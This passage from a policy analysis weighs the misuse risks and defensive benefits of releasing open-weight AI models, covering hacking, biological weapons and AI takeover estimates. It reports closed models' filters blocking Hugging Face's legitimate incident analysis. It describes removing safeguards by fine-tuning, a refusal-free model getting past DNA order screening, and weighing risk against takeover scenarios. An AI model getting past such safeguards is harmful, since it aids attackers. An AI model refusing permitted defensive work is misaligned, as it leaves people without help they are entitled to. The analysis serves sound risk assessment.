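Second, investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own machines. Suppose they identify GLM-5.3 in one in ten of the attacks that involve it. If there had been five such attacks, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none was publicly traced to the model. Providers of closed models can check their own records, so counts of attributed attacks will tend to make closed models look worse than open ones, even if criminals use both equally.

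The quiet September after GLM-5.3's release also doesn't show that a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have been followed by an equally quiet period. The leak would have given attackers the model before trusted organisations had used it to find and repair flaws, whereas GLM-5.3 arrived after that head start.

### The October incidents

A wave of serious flaws and reported hacks followed later that month, which people named "Black October". The best-known flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

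According to an update that Lambert linked to in the notes to his 25 October podcast, the PHP flaws had not yet caused a disaster. That doesn't show whether an AI model helped anyone find the flaws or use them in an attack.

Lambert mentions three other incidents in the podcast notes and his article of 30 October. GitLab, where programmers store and share code, disclosed a critical flaw. LiteLLM, software that connects programs to AI models, had a security incident on 21 October. At the end of the month, Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paused withdrawals after a suspected theft.

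The dates of these incidents are consistent with AI changing hacking, but they don't show which model, if any, the attackers used. Lambert warns against reading much into the Binance case because criminals have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years. None of these four cases is evidence for or against open weights unless investigators trace it to a particular model.

The evidence that attackers use AI at all is better. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports, one on criminal hacking and one on an espionage campaign that AI largely carried out. In both, the attackers used Claude, a closed model. Anthropic could describe what they did because it ran the service.

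Japan's AI Safety Institute also cites reports of attackers who took over cloud computers and ran an open-weight model on them, according to 日本時事新聞. That would let them use a large model without paying for the hardware. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, security researchers worried that it made advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to get, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but their concern doesn't show that anyone used the model in an attack.

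### What Lambert changed his mind about

On 30 October, nine weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his prediction, but that he was "nervous about it" and wasn't a cybersecurity expert. He thought the chaos had so far affected only companies that run large digital services, but that this could change.

He mainly revised the word "fine", by which he had meant that society would get through a difficult period. He accepted that he should have said so. He now expected the number of flaws people were finding to force an expensive change in how the whole software industry works. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

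After this revision, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Lambert and the more careful of the people he criticised both expect more incidents and a costly period of repair. They still disagree about how bad it will get and whether open weights are a major cause.

October's events don't settle the second point, but the Firefox study suggests how open-weight and closed models could make each other more dangerous. When defenders use closed models to find more flaws, they publish more fixes, and anyone with GLM-5.3 can try to turn those fixes into attacks on people who haven't updated.

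### What GLM-5.3 added for attackers

The tests differ in how well they show how much each release helped attackers beyond what they could already do, because attackers could use only some of the comparison models. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview shows how capable GLM-5.3 had become, but criminals had no ordinary way to get Mythos Preview. Its comparison with safeguarded Claude models is more useful, because anyone can try to misuse those. Epoch AI's $1,000 is the price of an attack with GLM-5.3. Measuring what the release added would require running the same test with GLM-5.2, a safeguarded closed model, and skilled people working without AI.

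The Japanese test comes closest to measuring the increase. GLM-5.2, which was already available to download when GLM-5.3 came out, reached the top tier on none of the 41 tasks, while GLM-5.3 reached it on eight. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because zero out of 41 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and GLM-5.3 succeeded on nearly 20%. Kimi K3, the other strong open-weight model available that summer, also failed to achieve arbitrary code execution in UK AISI and CAISI's test.

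Closed models narrow the difference only for attackers who can get past their safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the top tier only once in the Japanese test. Claude Fable 5, which was sold publicly, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so anyone who defeated its safeguards would have had a better tool than GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues' simple techniques didn't work on safeguarded Claude models, but a well-funded group might have better ones. For most criminals, then, GLM-5.3 was probably considerably better than anything they could use before, at least for writing exploits.

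State agencies employ people who write exploits and can buy others, so GLM-5.3 may save them money and time without letting them do anything new. The novice in the earlier calculation gains a lot relative to their starting point, but the absolute gain is small unless Saxe is right that the model also helps with everything else. GLM-5.3 is likely to have the largest effect on organised criminals who can handle the rest of an attack but lack good exploits of their own.

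How long that advantage lasted depends on the next release. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks. If it is also at least as good as GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, and if Moonshot AI would have published it anyway, withholding GLM-5.3 would have kept that level of skill from most criminals for about ten weeks. If both companies had withheld their models, most criminals would have had to wait until a third company published an equivalent.

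During those ten weeks, Z.ai's training method alone would not have helped a criminal gang much, because the $1,000 that Epoch AI spent on each Firefox attack paid only for running a model that Z.ai had already trained.

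## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

Attempts to kill large numbers of people with biological or chemical weapons are very rare, while cyberattacks happen every day. Researchers have too few attempts to compare before and after a model's release, so they study things that might come before an attack. Zhang lists three main methods. In automated tests, a program scores a model's responses to set questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length to find out how much it would help someone with bad intentions. In uplift trials, some people attempt a task with a model and others without one.

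All three measure the danger only indirectly. Testers mostly use harmless tasks, and a model that correctly answers questions about laboratory work may be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

In a 2023 exercise, Gopal and colleagues had participants pose as attackers and make openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, one with its refusals removed. The ordinary version usually refused, while the modified one gave some participants nearly all the information they were looking for. Kapoor and colleagues objected that no participants worked with ordinary search alone. Uplift trials need that comparison group to measure how much a model helps beyond what people could find by searching.

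Later studies often included such a group. Most tested only planning on paper or looking things up, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The few hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated possible harm by checking how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that this method doesn't account for determined attackers, who can retrain the model. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss before its release in August 2025, trying to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

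OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the level OpenAI calls High, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They assumed that this attacker could not have trained a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

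In the first part of the retraining, the researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general tests stayed about the same. In the second part, they worked on its biological skill by training it to use a web browser while it reasoned and giving it practice questions from public collections and OpenAI's own. Some of these questions were meant to improve its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

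They then compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public one. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. On four other tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, it did about as well as o3 on average.

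Against other open-weight models, the retrained gpt-oss generally came out ahead, though often not by much:

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in procedures | slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | no clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
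| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | clearly ahead of the others |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | 3–5 points ahead of R1-0528 with a browser |

On most tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss, the version attackers would first download. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but posed "minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that even the retrained model did not reach High capability, and the company published the weights.

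Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Outsiders can remove refusals cheaply and connect a model to a search engine, so a group with far less than a million dollars could probably get much of the same improvement.

### What OpenAI's conclusion depends on

OpenAI's finding of little added risk holds only because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had already published their models. If they had kept their weights private, OpenAI would have had to compare gpt-oss with older open-weight models and with closed ones, and the difference would probably have been larger. The test didn't measure how much the three companies' releases had added to the risk. OpenAI's researchers recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of releases could reach the High threshold even if each added little.

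gpt-oss scored below a version of o3 that had no refusals and that attackers could not get. This shows that gpt-oss had limited skill, but not that attackers already had something as good. o3 also wasn't OpenAI's most worrying model, since by August 2025 the company was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry.

The researchers didn't retrain the rival models, which might also have improved, so the test makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other weaknesses make it look safer: the specialist training data was fairly small, the model had only simple tools, and the researchers didn't try further pretraining on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Many of the differences between models were only a few points, about the size of the random variation on some tests.

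OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had a stake in the result. But it tried harder to make its model dangerous than most developers do, and it brought in an outside organisation for some of the tests. Its conclusion seems reasonable for that one release in August 2025, but it can't be extended to a stronger model or to releasing weights in general.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet but no AI models. The companies' safety filters were off, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight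 models.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results don't show that the models helped, but with only nine successes in total, they are weak evidence against a benefit.

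The secondary results lean slightly towards the models:

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the cell-growing task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Intermediate steps at which the group was ahead, out of 22 | 21 | 1 |

The difference on the cell-growing task just missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants but met it among regular attenders. People with AI models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the help is probably modest, but the models could also have made no difference or more than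 doubled the rate.

The trial was too small for its main question because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, but they had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

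The participants' own experience helps explain the results. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in a task that involved working out DNA sequences and choosing the right supplies, they often made mistakes that beginners have trouble noticing.

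### What mid-2025 models can show about late-2026 ones

The trial is good evidence that high test scores don't translate directly into laboratory success. The models already scored higher than experts on several written tests in mid-2025, but about 95% of the people who used them failed to complete the central tasks. A newer model with higher scores may have the same problem, since many of the participants' difficulties were with manual skill and judgement.

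The trial is poor evidence that late-2026 models are equally unhelpful. By December 2026, anyone could download considerably stronger models than those Hong and colleagues' participants used. Some of the failures were in computer work, such as handling DNA sequences, where models have probably improved most. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make far fewer errors of this kind, and caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. People may also have become better at asking models for help. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to AI models never uploaded a picture of their work.

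The trial also did not include experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an assessment of a closed OpenAI model from June 2026. SecureBio's specialists found that the model gave experts meaningful help with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that AI agents could let experts try out far more designs. A model that is of little use to a novice could therefore still be of considerable use to a trained scientist who already has a laboratory.

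### Current open-weight models in biology and chemistry

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with 12 other open models on 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in molecular biology. To score on a question, a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. SecureBio wrote the test and has also run it on closed models:

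| Model | Weights | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | closed | about 60% | SecureBio |
| Kimi K3 | open | 59.3% | Reflection AI |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | open | 59.0% | Reflection AI |
| GPT-5.5, version before release, April 2026 | closed | 56.2% | SecureBio |
| Beam | open | 48.5% | Reflection AI |
| Lowest of the 13 open models | open | 43.2% | Reflection AI |

All 13 open models beat the median human expert, which takes a score of 33%. They include gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had judged to be below High even after retraining, so beating experts on this test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. But the table suggests that open-weight models are close behind closed ones in this kind of knowledge. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 less than four months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 scored three points higher than GPT-5.5. The two testers' methods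 may differ slightly, so the order of the top four means little.

There is less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models beat PhD-level experts on some tasks in chemistry and biology. But several assessments that cover both kinds of weapon mostly test biology. OpenAI's High level applies to both, but the four tests OpenAI designed or adapted for gpt-oss were about biology. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open release of a programming model, also concentrates on biological agents.

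Official testing has gaps too. The July assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI focused on its cyber skills, and Moonshot AI's announcement didn't cover biology or chemistry either. Later releases such as Beam are now compared against a baseline that includes Kimi K3, although its own effect on biological risk had received little public scrutiny before it became part of that baseline.

### The thresholds that closed developers use

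Several developers of closed models add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of biological or chemical capability. *BioTIER* (2026) reports how some recent closed models compare with those levels. The table lists these models alongside the open models whose developers published a judgement.

| Model | Weights | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons; below the level for helping experts with new ones |
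| GPT-5.5 | closed | High |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | below Google DeepMind's critical level |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | below High |
| Code World Model | open | release unlikely to add catastrophic risk |
| Beam | open | "Limited" |

Reflection AI's rating, unlike the others, is relative. Beam counts as Limited if it does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models, whereas OpenAI's High level refers to what a model would let a novice do. If every open-weight model could help a novice build a weapon, another equally capable model would still be rated Limited. The rating therefore doesn't show whether the open models in circulation are safe.

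Kimi K3 scored slightly above a model that OpenAI treats as High under its rules on one test of general knowledge. One test isn't enough to decide whether Kimi K3 would also count as High, and nobody has shown publicly that it would, but it would be unwise to assume that it falls below. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Developers of open-weight models can't respond to such doubt as dependably, since users can remove the safeguards.

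The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because monitoring and account bans reduce some of the risk from closed models.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous questions, even before anyone tampers with them. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

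Closed models vary in how often they refuse dangerous questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. But providers can tighten safeguards after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous questions after Google updated the service. SecureBio argues that even the best closed safeguards offer little practical security if people can freely download a permissive model that is nearly as capable. This is largely true for questions both models can answer, but less so for the most advanced work, where a closed model's lead of a few months may still matter.

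### Practical barriers and rare disasters

Besides knowing what to do, someone making a weapon has to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, and do delicate work that people normally learn through supervised practice. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and divided the work into separate tasks. Real attackers would have to arrange all of this themselves, so they would probably fail even more often.

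These barriers put a ceiling on what a model can add by supplying knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 10% chance of getting what it needs, a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work successfully and a 10% chance of managing everything else. Even with perfect knowledge, it would succeed only 0.05% of the time:

> 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005

If the group had a 40% chance of working out the right plan without the model, its overall chance of success would be 0.02%. A model that always gave it the right plan would raise that to 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

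Models may weaken the other barriers too. The cell-growing task suggests that they can help with some practical work. DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, but SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals could usually get past one commercial screening program. It used a known method that would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out, and the version with safeguards refused to try.

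A rise from 0.02% to 0.05% sounds negligible, but the harm from a success could be enormous. If one such group makes an attempt every two years, and a success would kill a million people, the expected number of extra deaths is:

> 0.5 attempts a year × 0.0003 × 1,000,000 deaths = 150 a year

No trial could directly measure a change this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 60,000 attempts with the model and as many without. The estimate of added deaths also depends heavily on the starting chance, which nobody knows. If that chance were a hundred times lower, the model would add 1.5 expected deaths a year instead of 150.

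How many expected deaths one release adds depends again on what else attackers could download. If another company would have published an equally helpful model three months later, the release adds about 38. If that would have taken two years, the release adds 300. A published training method alone would not give such a group an equally helpful model.

State weapons programmes already have laboratories and trained scientists, so they would face fewer practical barriers than a novice in using a model's advice. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes.

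## What defenders and researchers gain

The formula for extra harm leaves out everyone who downloads a model for a good purpose. A security team can use GLM-5.3 to find and fix the same software flaws that a gang would use it to exploit. If defenders make better use of a release than attackers, fewer attacks can succeed even as attackers become more capable. The outcome depends on who adopts the model, how fast they adopt it, and how soon the fixes reach people who use the software.

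### Finding flaws and installing fixes

Suppose attackers and defenders search the same software independently, and that attackers find flaws at a rate a and defenders at a rate d. The chance that attackers find a given flaw first is:

> a / (a + d)

In an invented example, defenders find three flaws for every one that attackers find, so attackers are the first to find 1/(1 + 3) = 25% of flaws. A new model then doubles the attackers' rate. If defenders use the model to triple their own rate, the attackers' share falls to 2/(2 + 9) ≈ 18%. If defenders don't use it, the attackers' share rises to 2/(2 + 3) = 40%.

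Defenders who find a flaw first still face the patch gap. Users are exposed from the day attackers turn the published fix into a working exploit until the day they install the update. If users take 20 days to install the update and attackers need 30 to build the exploit, nobody is exposed. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox study, the same users are exposed for 18 days.

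### Saxe's argument

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, expects defenders to benefit more than attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) points out that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more chips. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He argues that skilled, well-funded teams can already break into any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds little to what they can do. Defenders are losing now, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. He adds that AI good enough for scams has been widely available for a few years without transforming crime.

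He argues that restrictions mostly hurt defenders. Attackers avoid relying on closed models because the companies monitor and block them. They can instead retrain open-weight models for crime, and these trail closed models by only a few months. Defenders who follow the rules lose access to the best tools.

This is a strong argument for selling closed models to defenders, but a weaker one for publishing weights, because publication removes the monitoring that deters attackers from using closed models. Saxe made that point himself shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June. He wrote that attackers who used the best models had previously risked leaving a record of their methods and targets, and that GLM-5.2 freed them from that risk. In July he still conceded that stronger American open-weight models would help attackers work unseen.

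He favours releasing them anyway, for two other reasons. He thinks stopping the spread would require more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on other issues. He also fears a world in which most AI in democracies runs on models under indirect Chinese control, including some that execute commands on important servers. Both may be good reasons, but neither shows that a release adds little to misuse.

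Counting defenders can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one organisation that has fallen behind. Good security teams elsewhere don't protect a hospital that has none. Download counts, such as the 410,074 in a month shown on Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, don't distinguish hospitals from criminal gangs. Organised criminals also stand to gain more than the elite teams Saxe has in mind.

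### Hugging Face and Z.ai

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model followed a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. AI agents, which turned out to be OpenAI's, then collected passwords and keys and spread through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend.

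Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, which the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

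Others have run into the same filters. SC Media quotes Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, who still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate work. Hugging Face earns its money from open models, but it says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted ones. It advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

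The benefits of releasing weights, like the risks, should be measured against what people could do otherwise. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have tried an older open-weight model, which might have been slower or missed more. It could also have arranged in advance for a provider to relax its filters, as Anthropic does for security professionals it has vetted. But it couldn't have trained its own model from a published method that week. Small defenders, like petty criminals, depend on released weights because they can't readily train models themselves.

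Z.ai's scanning of open-source software is weaker evidence for releasing weights. The company argued when it announced GLM-5.3 in August that small security teams and open-source developers should have tools as good as those of a few closed companies. Baptista and Chen report that its "Open Source Shield" programme would audit selected projects and give defenders access to the model. According to Axios, Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity.

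On 18 August, the Italian technology company noze looked at the public register behind that figure, which listed 2,436 findings in 269 projects. The register gave details of only 53, so outsiders couldn't check the rest. One security firm, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the findings, and university laboratories had submitted many others. The weights of GLM-5.3 were not yet public. Z.ai and its partners could have done this work with a closed model, much as Anthropic did.

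### Early access to a closed model

Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 50 partners first used the model on their own software, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found the first 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

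Restricted access gives defenders a head start of roughly five to seven months over open release, but few defenders get it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, and says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Two hundred partners are at most 0.2% of that number. Anthropic expected other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but later reported that people could download a comparable one in less than three.

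Defenders can also lose access to a closed model because of other people's decisions. SC Media notes that the US government temporarily restricted access to Mythos and Fable. Nobody can cut off access this way once defenders have downloaded a model.

Since August, Anthropic has tried a middle course. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results without using the model directly. This could spread repairs more widely than the skill to attack. But Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, objects to a wider pattern in which companies develop repairs in private and give them to paying or vetted members first, while everyone else who runs the same open-source program has to wait.

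### Slow repairs

Glasswing's record is also the best test of whether defenders can turn discoveries into safety. Besides its partners' work, Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes a count. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
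| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired in a new version | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Some reports were recent, and a fix protects only users who install the new version.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 repairs, 15 more than in early September, while the list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's total of 629 includes repairs by maintainers who never answered the report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives Anthropic's September total as 421, so by Anthropic's count repairs rose by 208 in two months. Even by that count, the list grew by about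 57 possible flaws for every new repair.

Neither count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, which outsiders mostly can't see. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and Anthropic sells Claude, so both have reasons to present the figures as they do. The security writer Schneier complained in the summer, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking the public to trust results it wouldn't release in detail.

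The delay comes mostly from the time people need to handle reports. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs, and CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) says that a single poor report can take hours or days to assess. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Severity ratings are also unreliable. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

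Companies that own their code have had more success with repairs. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws, while open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported by late May. Saxe's argument fits those companies well but fits volunteers much less well, because publishing a strong model gives volunteers more reports to read as well as a tool for writing repairs.

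A finished fix may still not reach users. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but not in the versions people run. Finding these gaps used to be very hard but is now very easy, for both attackers and defenders. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that developers need to release fixes faster because AI agents can build exploits from public clues.

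So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to the company. Most may never have been very useful to criminals, or defenders may have repaired the useful ones in time. The count excludes the thousands of flaws still awaiting repair. Garrity thinks other people will independently find many of those, in which case attackers with similar tools could find them too.

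These figures suggest that a wide release is most likely to help defenders who can repair and update their own systems within days.

### Harms without a quick repair

Software is unusual because a fix costs almost nothing to copy, and biology has no equivalent. A model that helps one group make a virus may also help scientists design a vaccine, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people, while the virus spreads by itself. A larger number of well-meaning users doesn't make up for that difference, so it would be a mistake to extend Saxe's argument about computer security to biological weapons.

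Some biological defences could work faster. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) suggests that DNA suppliers could remove most of the added risk from amateurs by using better screening software and seriously checking customers. He says these measures aren't in place, and he doesn't expect them to be enough once models help experts develop new weapons. Suppliers could introduce the measures without open weights.

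The argument that open weights help defenders also applies poorly to sexual images made without consent. The person in the picture gains no protection from being able to download the same image model.

### Research that needs the weights

Safety researchers can learn a lot by questioning a closed model, but some experiments require the weights. Greenblatt lists retraining a model in any way, studying a version that never refuses, and examining the numbers inside the network as it runs.

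Research on removing safeguards shows why this access matters. A researcher takes a model that its developer has tried to make safe, trains it on harmful material as an attacker would, and counts the training steps until the dangerous skill returns. Casper says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the best protections added in post-training usually last for a few dozen steps, or a couple of hundred at most, which an attacker could complete in a short run.

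Filtering the data before pretraining works better than adding protections afterward. Casper describes a project with EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford in which researchers removed much of the text on biological hazards before they trained a model. The model was about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as models with earlier post-training protections. Attackers had to supply the missing knowledge in their own data, whereas a model trained to refuse already has it. Casper calls the result a proof of concept, because filtering trillions of tokens accurately is hard and nobody fully understands how the training text shapes later skills.

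Much of this work makes open-weight models safer, so part of its value is reducing a risk that releases create. Researchers can also test many protections on small or old models, and in those cases another frontier release adds little to what they can learn. They do need strong models to check whether results still hold for them, or to study behaviour that weaker models don't show.

### The argument from larger risks

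Greenblatt makes the most ambitious case for tolerating the harm. He considers open-weight models good enough to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons, and guesses that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. The comparison is a world with no such releases and well-guarded closed models. Most of the deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year:

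> 0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year
>
> 100,000 ÷ 30 million ≈ 0.33% a year

The total of 100,000 therefore requires either an added chance of about 0.33% or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

He thinks ordinary benefits such as economic growth wouldn't justify this harm. But he is more worried about losing control of far more powerful AI systems later, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights could lower that risk by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by showing the public and governments what AI can do.

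His estimates make the required benefit look small. He expects takeover and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion of 8 billion people:

> 100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion = 1/16,000

A year of releases would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it cut the larger risk by one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity on average, the cut would have to be one part in 80, which is much harder to believe. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks future AI is.

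It also depends on releases lowering the larger risk at all. Outside researchers can use the same weights to make AI more capable, as those who built on Qwen's weights did, and Greenblatt thinks this is probably harmful on balance. A release may also reveal training advances that rivals didn't know. If releases bring dangerous systems even slightly closer, they could cancel a benefit of one part in 16,000. Greenblatt also mentions that free models may have the opposite effect by cutting the leading companies' profits and so their investment. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger.

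The benefit of public awareness may not require releasing weights either. Anthropic says Mythos Preview, which most people could never use, started broad discussions in the software industry and with governments. Greenblatt says the case for open weights would be much weaker if closed companies gave outside safety researchers better access.

He wouldn't campaign for such releases, but he thinks people who mainly fear a takeover shouldn't campaign against them. He also calls it aggressive for a company to impose this risk on everyone unilaterally. His view would change once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, copy and sustain themselves without human help, or significantly accelerate research on biological weapons. He wrote this in June 2025, and the models people can download in late 2026 are closer to having those abilities.

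## Which restrictions act on which route

An attacker can get a dangerous capability by downloading a model that already has it. If there isn't one, he can wait for a developer to learn the training method, or to distil a closed model, and publish the result. A well-funded group can also train a model of its own. Most restrictions act directly on only one or two of these routes:

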